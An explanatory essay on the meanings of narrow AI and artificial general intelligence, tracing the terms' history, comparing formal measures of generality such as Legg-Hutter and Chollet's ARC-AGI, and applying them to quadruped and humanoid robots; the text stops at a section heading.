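# Narrow AI, artificial general intelligence, and how to classify quadruped and humanoid robots

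## What narrow AI and artificial general intelligence mean

Narrow AI is an artificial intelligence system that performs well only on a limited, specified set of tasks. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system with roughly a person's range of abilities, including the ability to take on new tasks. Definitions of AGI differ on whether physical tasks count. This difference matters more for robots than for chatbots, because it determines whether the term AGI can apply to work such as walking, lifting or folding.

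Quadruped and humanoid robots are hard to classify because one machine can have a body suited to hundreds of jobs, software for only one of them, and a remote operator who does what the software can't. Part of the confusion comes from the terms "narrow AI" and "artificial general intelligence", which have changed meaning more than once.

### A chess computer, a protein model and a person

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is the usual example of narrow AI. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, used it in a Science Friday radio interview, *‘Artificial General Intelligence’ Is Apparently Coming. What Is It?* (2025), along with AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go. Both were superhuman at their game and could do nothing else. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold is also narrow AI. It predicts the three-dimensional shape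 of a protein from its amino acid sequence, which is extremely useful to biologists, but it cannot take a chess position as input.

A person plays worse chess than Deep Blue and cannot work out a protein's shape by thinking about it, but can learn the rules of chess in an afternoon, cook dinner, calm a child and start an unfamiliar job after a week's instruction.

Comparing narrow AI with artificial general intelligence involves two separate quantities, performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a given task, usually compared with people. Generality is the range of tasks and conditions over which it reaches a stated standard. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026), George Musser contrasts pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word of a text), which were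 barely articulate but general. A robot may therefore be very good at its task but very narrow, or clumsy but fairly general.

Neither term has a fixed threshold, though researchers have proposed several formal measures to supply one. Mitchell (2024), in *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, an article in *Science*, classifies a phone's speech recognition as narrow because it can transcribe dictation but cannot respond to it intelligently. Yet the software works across many voices, accents and background noises, so it is narrow in its task but fairly broad in the conditions it can handle. The same is often true of robots.

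Some researchers reject the idea of general intelligence. "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," the psychologist Alison Gopnik says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* She argues that different problems need different abilities, which can conflict. Young children, for example, learn fast and flexibly but plan badly. Mitchell similarly holds that human intelligence suits the environments people live in, not every environment. This objection is sound if "general" means "unlimited", but weaker if the word is comparative. Xu (2024), in *Response to “Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence”*, argues that "general" was always meant as a contrast with systems built for one domain, and that a general system may rely on specialised knowledge as long as it can learn to master unfamiliar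 domains. This definition easily includes people but excludes Deep Blue.

### Weak and strong AI are a different distinction

Many writers use "weak AI" as another name for narrow AI, and "strong AI" for AGI. The philosopher John Searle gave the terms different meanings when he introduced them in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He defined weak AI as the view that the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind, for instance because it lets psychologists test hypotheses more precisely. Strong AI is the claim that a computer with the right program is a mind and literally understands things.

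Searle's main target was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In Searle's example, a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp and storms out of the restaurant without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, a program of this type can answer no, even though the story doesn't include that detail. By the definitions above, this was very narrow AI, but supporters of strong AI held that the machine understood the stories.

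Searle disputed the claim that running a program is enough for understanding by imagining an English speaker, locked in a room, who follows written rules for matching one set of Chinese symbols to another. The answers could pass for a native speaker's, but the person understands no Chinese. Some critics replied that the whole system of person, rules and paper understands. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rules, do everything mentally, and still understand no Chinese. The argument does not depend on how many subjects a program handles, so it succeeds or fails equally against a program that handles only restaurant stories and one that handles every subject.

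Whether a robot is narrow or general doesn't depend on whether it has a mind. A machine could do everything a person can do without having a mind, and a narrow machine could in principle have one. IBM's explainer *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* also separates intelligence from consciousness. Under its definitions, a system would need average human intelligence to count as AGI, and consciousness as well to count as strong AI.

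### From an arms-control paper to a company charter

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which warned that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could set off an arms race. Gubrud used the term to mean AI that is at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can be used in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. The paper's examples are running a mine or a factory, piloting an airplane, analysing intelligence data and planning a battle. Gubrud added that such systems need not be "conscious".

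This definition is about physical operations, but Gubrud wrote throughout of replacing human *brains*. A system that ran a mine would count even if other machines did all the digging. The first definition of AGI thus already separated the part that decides from the part that moves, though it required that the deciding part be able to direct the moving part.

Gubrud's phrase had little effect at the time. The term spread by another route, which Ben Goertzel describes in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*. Around 2002, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities and did not like their working title, "Real AI". Goertzel told the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that the title was too edgy, since narrow AI is also real AI in its own sense. Goertzel asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for Goertzel,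 suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later, when someone pointed it out.

The futurist Ray Kurzweil was then using "strong AI" for roughly the same idea, with "narrow AI" as its opposite. Goertzel and Pennachin objected to "strong AI" because it already had Searle's meaning, and because its natural opposite, "weak", seemed insulting to the people who had built systems like Deep Blue, which played chess well. "General" had the advantage of recalling the *g* factor, psychologists' name for whatever makes people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Goertzel conceded that no real system would ever be totally general. *Artificial general intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007) presented the term as a name for a previously unnamed body of work that explicitly aimed to engineer general intelligence in the short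 term.

Joanna Bryson, who was doing AI research in those years, told Scientific American that the term worked as "a pejorative" because it divided researchers into those pursuing the real goal and those wasting their time on limited ones. She added that some of the supposedly limited work, such as teaching computers to play games, later helped the whole field. The word "narrow" still sounds slightly contemptuous, which is undeserved, since a protein predictor is no worse for being unable to chat.

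In April 2018, OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is now probably the most quoted definition, and it differs considerably from Gubrud's. It requires systems to outperform people rather than equal them, it measures work by its economic value, and it covers "most" of that work, where Gubrud's definition covered "essentially any" phase of an operation.

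### How physical work dropped out

The founders of AI expected machines to do manual work. In 1965 Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do". In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as predicting that in three to eight years a machine would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and have a fight. Mitchell quotes both predictions as statements of the field's original goal.

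The best-known test in this older spirit is the coffee test, which others derived from a prediction by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. He said in a 2007 interview that each robot would "do one thing well" but that nobody would ever see one make a cup of coffee. Charcoal Design's *An Unachievable Goal?* (2007), a blog post written within days, quotes his list of what the job involves: walking to a house with some kind of vision system, opening the door properly, going the wrong way and coming back, finding the kitchen, and detecting what might be a coffee machine. In the version of the test on Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence*, a machine must enter an average American home, find the coffee machine, coffee, water and a mug, and brew a cup by pushing the right buttons. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) lists the test among possible working definitions and says that if a robot could do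 this, perhaps we should consider it generally intelligent.

The caution is reasonable because the test covers only one kind of generality, doing a single task in many places. That is demanding, but a vending machine can make coffee, so the difficulty lies entirely in the unfamiliar house. A company could in principle build a robot that made coffee in any kitchen in the country but could not wash the cup afterwards. The robot would pass the test and still be narrow by the definition at the head of this section. The Charcoal Design post raised a related doubt at the time. Wozniak believed that a robot would have to learn the job as a person does, over many years, but the post argued that engineers could program even a very complex task once they fully understood it.

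Later definitions dropped physical tasks such as making coffee. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* describes how the definition narrowed from any task a human could do, including making coffee or fixing a car, to any task a human could do at a computer, and then to only the economically valuable computer tasks. DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis describes AGI as able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and measures it with the kinds of mental tests psychologists give to people. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reserves the term for AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, and lists general-purpose robotics as something AGI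 might lead to.

Mitchell told Scientific American that researchers adjusted the definition of AGI after finding that beating people at chess or answering search queries is much easier than building a robot to fold laundry or fix plumbing. Once it was clear that machines would go on struggling to handle objects, Mitchell said, common definitions lost their connection with the physical world. This difference in difficulty is known as Moravec's paradox, first described in 1988: what people find hard is often easy for computers, while what people find easy, such as turning a doorknob, is hard for machines.

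The order of events fits this account, but it may not be the full explanation. Gubrud's paper separated brain from body before any such retreat, and the companies behind the best-known recent definitions mostly make software, which gives them an obvious reason to measure software. Mitchell reads the "most" in OpenAI's charter as leaving out jobs that need physical intelligence, but the charter mentions neither cognitive nor physical work. People pay plumbers and roofers, so their work is economically valuable and counts toward the total. The word "most" lets a system without a body qualify only if enough of the economy's valuable work happens at a desk.

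The definitions matter again because people now say that AGI exists. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that his personal opinion was much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes that neither of them named a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no generally accepted test exists. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) repeats OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit humanity but does not define the term. The results that the AGI Society cites for Astra come from mathematics, programming, puzzles in unfamiliar simulated environments and other work on a computer. They are strong evidence under a cognitive definition, but they do not show that the model can do physical tasks such as greasing a car, which Minsky's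 definition requires.

### What a robot consists of

A language model is more or less one piece of software, so classifying the model means classifying that software. A robot has several parts, which often come from different makers and differ considerably in the range of situations they can handle.

The first part of a robot is its body, which consists of the frame, the joints and their motors, the battery, and sensors such as cameras and gauges of joint angle and tilt. The body limits what the robot can do whatever software it runs, so a robot without hands can't tie a knot.

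The next level is the low-level controller, software that reads the sensors, compares each joint's position with its target position, and corrects the motor's force, typically hundreds or thousands of times a second. On a legged robot, software at this level or just above it also keeps the robot upright when someone shoves it. Engineers can write the control rules by hand or have a computer learn a policy, a function that turns sensor readings into the robot's next movements. A policy for walking doesn't need information about the purpose of the trip.

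The layer above this one chooses tasks. On a simple machine it is a list of steps that an engineer wrote in advance, such as going to a point, taking a photograph and going to the next point. On other machines it is a planning program, or a language model that breaks an instruction such as "clear the table" into steps. Some recent systems combine the layers in a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. One learned model then handles much of both the task selection and the movement.

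The last part is often a person, who may control every movement from a distance (teleoperation) or only pick the next task and step in when the robot gets stuck. A video of a robot loading a dishwasher looks the same whether a policy or a person is moving the arms, so the video alone doesn't show what the software can do.

The common names for robots refer mostly to the body. A quadruped is a robot with four legs. A humanoid has roughly the human layout, with a torso, two arms and usually two legs, though some makers put the upper half on wheels. Makers build humanoids largely because stairs, shelves, door handles and tools already suit the human shape. A purpose-built robot has a body, software or both designed for a specified set of jobs. A robot vacuum cleaner is purpose-built in both respects, and its body, a low disc with a brush underneath, can only clean floors. A general-purpose body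 is hardware that could physically do many jobs, whatever its software can do.

A general-purpose body does not give a robot general intelligence, just as a computer that runs only a chess program is general-purpose hardware doing a narrow job. Wozniak also compared robots to personal computers in *Apple Co-Founder Looks to Robotics and Artificial Intelligence* (Vizard, 2007). He hoped for robots that users could easily program for particular tasks, as they do with computers, instead of robots that come with their functions already set.

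Suppose a warehouse buys a humanoid robot with two good arms, five-fingered hands and cameras. Its software can only make it move plastic bins from a rack to a conveyor belt. It does this all day and corrects itself well when a bin sits crooked. If someone asks it to wipe down the rack, nothing happens, because no part of the software connects that request to any movement. Now suppose a technician uses a headset and gloves to control the robot, walks it to the staff kitchen and makes a pot of coffee with it. This shows that the hardware was not what limited the robot, but it is not evidence about the software, because the technician was in control.

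Whether this robot is narrow depends on which part or system the word refers to, so anyone who calls it narrow has to specify one. The body is not narrow, since the same hands moved bins and made coffee. The balance controller has only one function, keeping the robot upright, but it may work on floors the robot has never stood on. The software that chooses tasks is about as narrow as software can be. The product the warehouse paid for is a bin-moving machine, and the robot and technician together form a different system.

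## The criteria proposed for generality

Almost any criterion for generality would classify the warehouse robot's software as narrow, because the software only moves bins. A robot that does a dozen chores badly is harder to classify, and so is one that does a single chore in any building it enters. Researchers have proposed several criteria that often lead to different classifications of such robots, mainly because some measure what a system can already do and others measure how readily it learns something new.

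### Counting tasks

The simplest criterion is breadth, meaning that a system is more general if it does more tasks well. A machine that does only one task fails this criterion, however well it does that task. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) quotes a version from Masum and colleagues, who equated intelligence with "doing well at a broad range of tasks". They wanted to rate AI systems by comparing them in pairs, much as chess federations rate players.

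The problem is that someone has to write the list of tasks, and they could count a robot that can pick up cups, plates and bowls as having one skill or three. Masum and colleagues acknowledged that they had not worked out which tasks to include or how to weight them, and Legg and Hutter consider the approach incomplete for that reason.

Bringsjord and Schimanski proposed that an agent is intelligent if and only if it excels at all the established tests of human intelligence, and later added tests of creativity and mechanical ability. Legg and Hutter object that such tests rely on the assumption that the test-taker is not a collection of special-purpose programs. That assumption is safe for humans, but a computer could have one program for number series, another for patterns of shapes and a third for verbal analogies. It might get a respectable IQ score and be almost useless at anything else.

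The same objection applies to lists of chores. If engineers program fifty chores one by one, the robot will pass a test of those fifty but fail at a chore they did not program. The number of tasks a robot completes is therefore good evidence of generality only if its developers did not have the list in advance.

### Success across many environments

Shane Legg, who had suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" to Goertzel, and the machine learning theorist Marcus Hutter tried to define intelligence without choosing a list. They informally define it as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formal definition covers every environment that a computer could in principle simulate, with one technical restriction on rewards.

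In this framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. The reward replaces instructions because a machine may not understand language, just as people train a dog with treats because they can't explain the trick to it. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one every time. If they are heavily biased, a good agent will notice after some rounds and change its guess, so performance in this framework depends on learning as well as initial skill.

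The measure is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, meaning the rule that picks its next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is one environment.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1, so V always lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer.
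- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ means that one multiplies score by weight for every environment and adds up the results.
- Υ(π), the total, is the agent's "universal intelligence".

Environments must be weighted because there are infinitely many and they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, if an intelligence test asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but people wouldn't call that the intelligent answer. Legg and Hutter conclude that a measure of intelligence should, on average, reward agents for preferring simpler explanations.

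*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for giving simpler environments more weight. This objection seems particularly strong for robots. A program describing a real kitchen, with its drawers, spills and sticking doors, would be extremely long, so the kitchen would have almost no weight in the total score. A robot could therefore gain less from mastering every kitchen in the world than from mastering a few trivial games.

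Still, the formula gives sensible results for some simple cases. Deep Blue does extremely well at chess, but chess is one fairly complex environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue scores almost nothing elsewhere. Legg and Hutter compare it with a very crude learner that keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed. Nine times out of ten it repeats whatever has earned the most reward, and otherwise it acts at random. This learner would lose every game of chess to Deep Blue, but it learns simple regularities in a huge number of environments and so scores higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent of Hutter's, is at the top of the scale. It considers every possible environment and every possible future before each move, and no real computer could run it. Legg and Hutter don't know where people would fall on the scale, but they suggest that humans might not score very high compared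 with some learning programs, since much of the brain specialises in handling input from human senses.

No program can compute K exactly for every environment, so nobody can calculate a robot's exact score from the formula. A practical test would have to run the agent on a sample of randomly generated environments and weight the results. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) note that building a test from the measure is not straightforward, and they set out to approximate it.

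The formula also has no separate term for a body. If π is a robot's control software, then the arms, wheels and cameras belong to the environment, because they come between the software's commands and the results. Working well on several bodies then counts as a kind of generality. If π is the whole machine, the body is part of the agent, and its generality doesn't include working on other bodies.

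### A specialist and a generalist

A small example shows how much the result depends on the measure. Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 4 bits and weights of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. A specialist scores 1 in the simplest environment and 0 in the other two, while a generalist scores 0.5 in all three.

The specialist's total is 1 × 1/4 = 0.25. The generalist's is 0.5 × (1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16), or about 0.22. The specialist comes out ahead. If one instead counts the tasks on which each system scores at least 0.5, the generalist passes three and the specialist only one. Other reasonable choices also change the result:

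| Measure | Specialist | Generalist | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg-Hutter sum, complexities 2, 3, 4 | 0.25 | 0.22 | Specialist |
| The same sum with complexities 4, 3, 2 | 0.06 | 0.22 | Generalist |
| Plain average of the three scores | 0.33 | 0.50 | Generalist |
| Number of tasks passed at 0.5 | 1 | 3 | Generalist |
| Number of tasks passed at 0.6 | 1 | 0 | Specialist |

Each robot is the same in every row. A customer who needs one job done without fail and a developer who wants to advertise many skills could disagree about which robot is better, and both could support their view with numbers.

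The second row also illustrates a problem that Legg and Hutter acknowledge. Complexity depends on the reference computer, because a program that is short in one programming language may be longer in another. Switching computers changes the complexities by at most a fixed number of bits, which matters little when the programs are long, but in this example two bits are enough to reverse the order. Legg and Hutter expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, but they say that nobody has found an elegant way to remove it.

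The real sum has infinitely many terms, so the example somewhat understates how much their measure rewards sufficient breadth. If the generalist also scored 0.5 in three more environments of 5 bits each, where the specialist scored 0, the generalist's total would rise to about 0.27 and it would lead.

### Learning from little

All the scores in that table measure results, and none shows how the system acquired its ability. François Chollet, the AI researcher behind the ARC-AGI tests, considers this the most important thing to know. According to ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, a developer with unlimited training data can make a system skilled at almost any task, which hides how well the system copes with anything new.

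Chollet's 2019 definition therefore makes intelligence a matter of how efficiently a system acquires skills. In simplified form, for a system that reaches a given level of skill:

intelligence = difficulty of generalization ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

The difficulty of generalization is roughly how far the new task goes beyond what the system's training covered. Prior knowledge is what the system started with, including anything its programmers built in, and experience is what it took in while learning. The full version expresses these quantities in terms of information and averages them over a range of tasks.

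Suppose two robots learn to fold shirts equally well, and the difficulty of learning this is 12 in some common unit. The first began with 4 units of relevant knowledge and needed 2 units of practice, so its ratio is 12 ÷ 6 = 2. The second began with 100 and needed 20, so its ratio is 12 ÷ 120 = 0.1. Although they fold equally well, the first robot is twenty times as intelligent by Chollet's measure, and we would expect it to learn to fold trousers much faster. A machine that got its skill entirely from stored answers would score close to zero, because it would do nothing beyond what it had been given.

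In practice, nobody knows how to measure everything a large model has absorbed in training, let alone what evolution has built into a child. Chollet's tests avoid this problem by using puzzles that require only very basic knowledge of the kind people seem to be born with. In the original format, the solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles are easy for people, and Chollet designed them to resist memorisation and brute force.

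Developers eventually beat the first version of ARC-AGI by using large amounts of computing power. ARC-AGI-2 was the response. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24 percent on ARC-AGI-2's private puzzles. That result is old and covers only contest entries, so it doesn't show what the leading models of late 2026 can do.

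The third version, which *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced in March, replaces the grids with interactive environments that the system has to explore. It measures "action efficiency", the number of moves a system needs to solve an environment on first contact. To beat the test, an AI system must need no more moves than people do, on average, across a private set of environments. The AGI Society's list of GPT-6 Astra's results includes puzzles in unfamiliar simulated environments, which have the same general format, so one can no longer assume that AI fails at this kind of task.

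Counting moves captures the experience a system gathers during the test but not what it learned beforehand, so it measures only part of Chollet's ratio. Keeping the environments private controls for that earlier learning only indirectly. Computing cost is a separate measure. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmark, reports that systems with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency, and presents this as support for Chollet's approach. The finding shows that accuracy leaves out a lot, but it compares cost with performance, and a system that costs less to run doesn't necessarily learn from few examples.

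*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that tests tied so closely to one class of abstract puzzle may measure aptitude for that class instead of general intelligence. This seems right about any single ARC-AGI score, but it doesn't count against the definition behind the tests. One could apply that definition to a robot by counting how many demonstrations or failed attempts it needs before it can do an unfamiliar chore. The count would matter more for a robot than in a puzzle, because each failed attempt takes time, drains the battery and sometimes breaks something.

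### Too little knowledge, too little time

Pei Wang, who designed an AGI system named NARS, defined intelligence in 1995 as a system's ability to "adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources", a definition that Legg and Hutter quote. Knowledge is insufficient because the system can face a problem that nobody prepared it for, and resources such as computing power are insufficient because it has to act before it can check every possibility. A program does not meet this definition if it works only when its builders have supplied all the relevant facts, or if it finds the right answer too late.

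Legg and Hutter consider resource limits either superfluous or wrong as part of a definition of intelligence. If all real machines have limited resources, the definition doesn't need to say so. If somebody discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that machines that used it were intelligent merely because they had plenty of computing power. They add that a rat with human-level abilities wouldn't count as more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller.

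The two definitions differ most on AIXI. It has the highest possible score on the Legg-Hutter measure, but by Wang's definition it seems not to be intelligent at all, since it never has to work with too little computation. Legg and Hutter's position is defensible for an abstract theory of intelligence, but Wang's is more useful for robots, because a robot that has started to fall has little time to compute a response. Two controllers that would choose equally well with an hour of computation may perform very differently when they have a few milliseconds and half the scene is out of view.

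### Who has to make the change

In *Generative AI vs. AGI*, Goertzel (2023) offers a criterion that requires no mathematics. He writes that a human generally has to reprogram or reconfigure a narrow system when the context, or what people want from it, changes slightly. A general system adapts by itself, applies what it has learned to new situations, and can handle problems quite different from the ones its creators had in mind. Legg and Hutter had made a similar comparison with chess, saying that if the rules changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers had done a good deal of work.

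The reprogramming criterion is probably the most practical one for assessing an actual robot, because it replaces a question about intelligence with one about who does the work. However, it leaves unclear what counts as reprogramming. Telling a robot in plain words to use the blue bins today is not reprogramming, and rewriting its code clearly is. Recording two hundred demonstrations of the new job and retraining the model falls somewhere between the two, and a buyer would want to know how many hours of skilled labour it takes.

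The criterion also leaves open what kind of change a robot must adapt to. A robot vacuum cleaner can map a new flat without an engineer's help, so it passes if the change is one of place. If the change is a new task, such as wiping the table, it fails completely. Most robots will pass for some changes and fail for others, so a buyer learns very little from a statement that a robot "adapts" if it doesn't specify the kind of change.

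Goertzel also notes a disagreement about whether narrow and general AI differ only in degree. What he calls the core AGI hypothesis holds that building a system with broad scope and strong generalization is qualitatively different from building a narrower one. Most researchers involved in the AGI conferences have assumed some version of this, but the wider field has reached no consensus. A company that adds one chore after another to its robot may never produce a general robot if the hypothesis is correct, but might do so by adding enough chores if it is wrong.

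Goertzel applied the criterion to the language models of mid-2023 and judged them narrow, although their scope was wider than any one person's. He preferred the term "closed-scope" because the models' abilities were tied to tasks that people had already written about on the internet. The term is useful whether or not one accepts his judgement today, because it can describe a system that handles a very broad range of tasks but cannot go beyond that range.

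### Whether people are general

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, 2026) argues that humans are not general intelligences, although much of the debate about AGI treats them as the model of one. According to the paper, people consider humans general because they define generality by what humans can do. Its main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history. He is good at chess only compared with other people, since a program on an ordinary modern computer plays far better. By that standard, humans are bad at chess, though most of them don't notice. They also can't match the animals that navigate by echo.

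On this view, evolution has made people specialists in surviving in the physical world, which would explain Moravec's paradox. If so, a robot that can cross a cluttered room and fold a towel is doing tasks that people specialize in, whereas a chess program is doing one that people do poorly.

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which they define as a system that can learn to exceed people at anything important people do, and can also learn useful things people can't do. They would measure how fast the system learns new tasks, and over what range. Their case for specialization rests partly on biology and economics, where limited resources tend to favour whoever is best suited to a niche, and partly on the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no single learning method works best on every problem. A system that divides a fixed amount of energy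 among endlessly many tasks will have almost none for each.

Hassabis and Elon Musk have replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argue that a brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough of these, and that people, with their limited memory and attention, will only ever handle a tiny fraction of possible problems.

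Goldfeder and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument here, because we can learn little about any actual person from what a brain could do with unlimited time. Their use of the theorem is less convincing. Legg and Hutter had already answered a similar argument by pointing out that the theorem assumes all problems are equally likely, whereas their measure gives problems different weights. Real kitchens and factories also have regularities, such as objects falling when dropped and doors turning on hinges, and a system that learns these can use them in many tasks. The argument from limited resources still holds, because a company that only needs to move bins will usually do better with a machine built for that task.

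As a goal, however, "superhuman adaptable intelligence" is closer to generality than its name suggests. A system that could learn *anything important* that people do would be extremely broad, and someone would still have to decide what is important, which brings back Masum's problem with the list. Much of the disagreement is about whether such a system should have its abilities in advance or learn them as needed.

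### General over a stated range

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) concludes that "general" has no meaning by itself. A claim that a system is general has to specify which tasks are possible, how likely each one is, how to score the results, and what resources the system may use, including time, memory, practice and outside tools. Without these, the claim is undefined and therefore neither true nor false.

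The specialist and the generalist fit this scheme well. The rows of the table differ in how likely or important each task is, or in how one scores success. Majumdar also defines a stricter measure, the highest score a system reaches on all but a stated share of its tasks. If the three tasks are equally likely, the generalist gets 0.5 whether almost no failures are acceptable or failure on two tasks out of three is, while the specialist gets 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

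Majumdar shows that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can turn a system that counts as general into one that doesn't. How much this matters depends on what counts as a small change. If the tester replaces one task in a hundred, an average score between 0 and 1 can fall by at most 0.01, so a system well above the pass mark will still pass. But if every cup in the test becomes a centimetre wider, each task is almost the same as before, yet a gripper that only just fitted the old cups will drop all the new ones. Robots face this second kind of change much more than chess programs do.

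Majumdar also rejects "human-level" as a definition, calling it a sociological comparison that can't support a theory. People differ greatly in ability, training and access to tools, and no standard list of human tasks exists. Human competence also depends on circumstances, since people fail at large sums that any calculator can do.

That is a fair criticism of the phrase on its own, but people can still serve as a yardstick. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, points out that human intelligence is the only example of general intelligence available for study, and that one can work from a single example while taking care not to mistake its incidental features for requirements. Xu's earlier defence of "general" as a contrast with systems built for one domain leads to much the same conclusion. A comparison with people needs to specify which people, doing what, and under which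 conditions, but it doesn't have to assume that people can do everything.

For household work, the range might be ten named chores in homes the worker has never seen. The comparison could be with healthy adults who have the usual tools and have had an hour's explanation, and the pass mark could be a result most householders would accept. A tester could vary the furniture, the objects and the wording of the request separately, then add an eleventh chore without warning to see how much help the system needed. The tester would also have to record any help from a remote operator.

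## Published scales of generality and how they treat physical skill

After choosing the tasks, the comparison group and the pass mark, a tester still needs a way to turn the results into a rating of how general the system is. Since 2023, several research groups have published scales for this, some with numbered levels and some with percentages. Most of these groups were thinking mainly of software, and on most of their scales a robot gets little or no credit for walking or handling objects well.

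### The Levels of AGI table

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024) presents an influential scale from Google DeepMind, a table with six levels of performance and two columns for generality. The group, which includes Shane Legg, first released the table in 2023 and has revised it since. They took the idea from the car industry's levels of driving automation, which they credit with making discussions of policy and progress clearer.

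From level 2 upward, the performance levels compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. For example, a system's English writing is compared only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English.

| Level | Performance | Narrow: a clearly scoped task or set of tasks | General: a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | | Calculator software, compilers | People doing small jobs through a computer, as on Amazon Mechanical Turk |
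| 1, Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini (2023 versions) |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri and other voice assistants, IBM's Watson | Not yet achieved |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | Not yet achieved |
| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | Not yet achieved |
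| 5, Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, the chess program Stockfish | Not yet achieved |

A system must reach a level on most cognitive tasks to earn it in the general column, though it may do better on some. The language models of September 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other things, so Morris and colleagues rated them as Emerging AGI. The revision of September 2025 renamed level 4, formerly "Virtuoso", but kept the 2023 ratings, so its "not yet achieved" labels are not evidence about the models of late 2026.

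Morris and colleagues don't provide a test for placing systems in their table. They leave open which tasks a test should include and what share of them a system must pass, though they expect the share to be very high and probably below 100 percent. They want testers to keep adding new tasks, because nobody can list everything a general system might do. Ruling out a level is easier, since this only requires finding some tasks that people can typically do and the system can't.

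"Levels of AGI" notes that physical abilities seem to lag behind the rest of AI, but also that a body might turn out to be necessary for learning some cognitive tasks. As a compromise, it concludes that physical ability "increases a system's generality" but is not a prerequisite for AGI. It does treat learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help as prerequisites.

However, the table has no place to record that increase. A system that answers legal questions and also lays bricks gets the same rating as one that only answers legal questions. A robot that does two hundred household chores stays in the narrow column unless it can also do a wide range of non-physical tasks. The closest thing to a robot that Morris and colleagues rate is a hypothetical car that drives itself anywhere, which they put at level 4 or 5 of the narrow column. This fits their definition, but it means the table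 can't distinguish a car that handles every road in the world from one that handles a single bus route equally well.

The table is more useful for remote-controlled robots. Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small jobs assigned by software, counts as general but not as AI because people supply the intelligence. The warehouse humanoid belongs in the same cell while a technician is remotely controlling it to make coffee.

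Morris and colleagues also rate what a system can do, whether or not anyone has put it to use. They rate DALL-E 2 as Expert, for example, but think it may be only Competent in practice, because most users can't write the prompts that produce its best work. The rating therefore describes how the system performs for skilled users, and the same caution seems necessary when rating a robot that its own engineers have set up for a demonstration.

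### Grades instead of two columns

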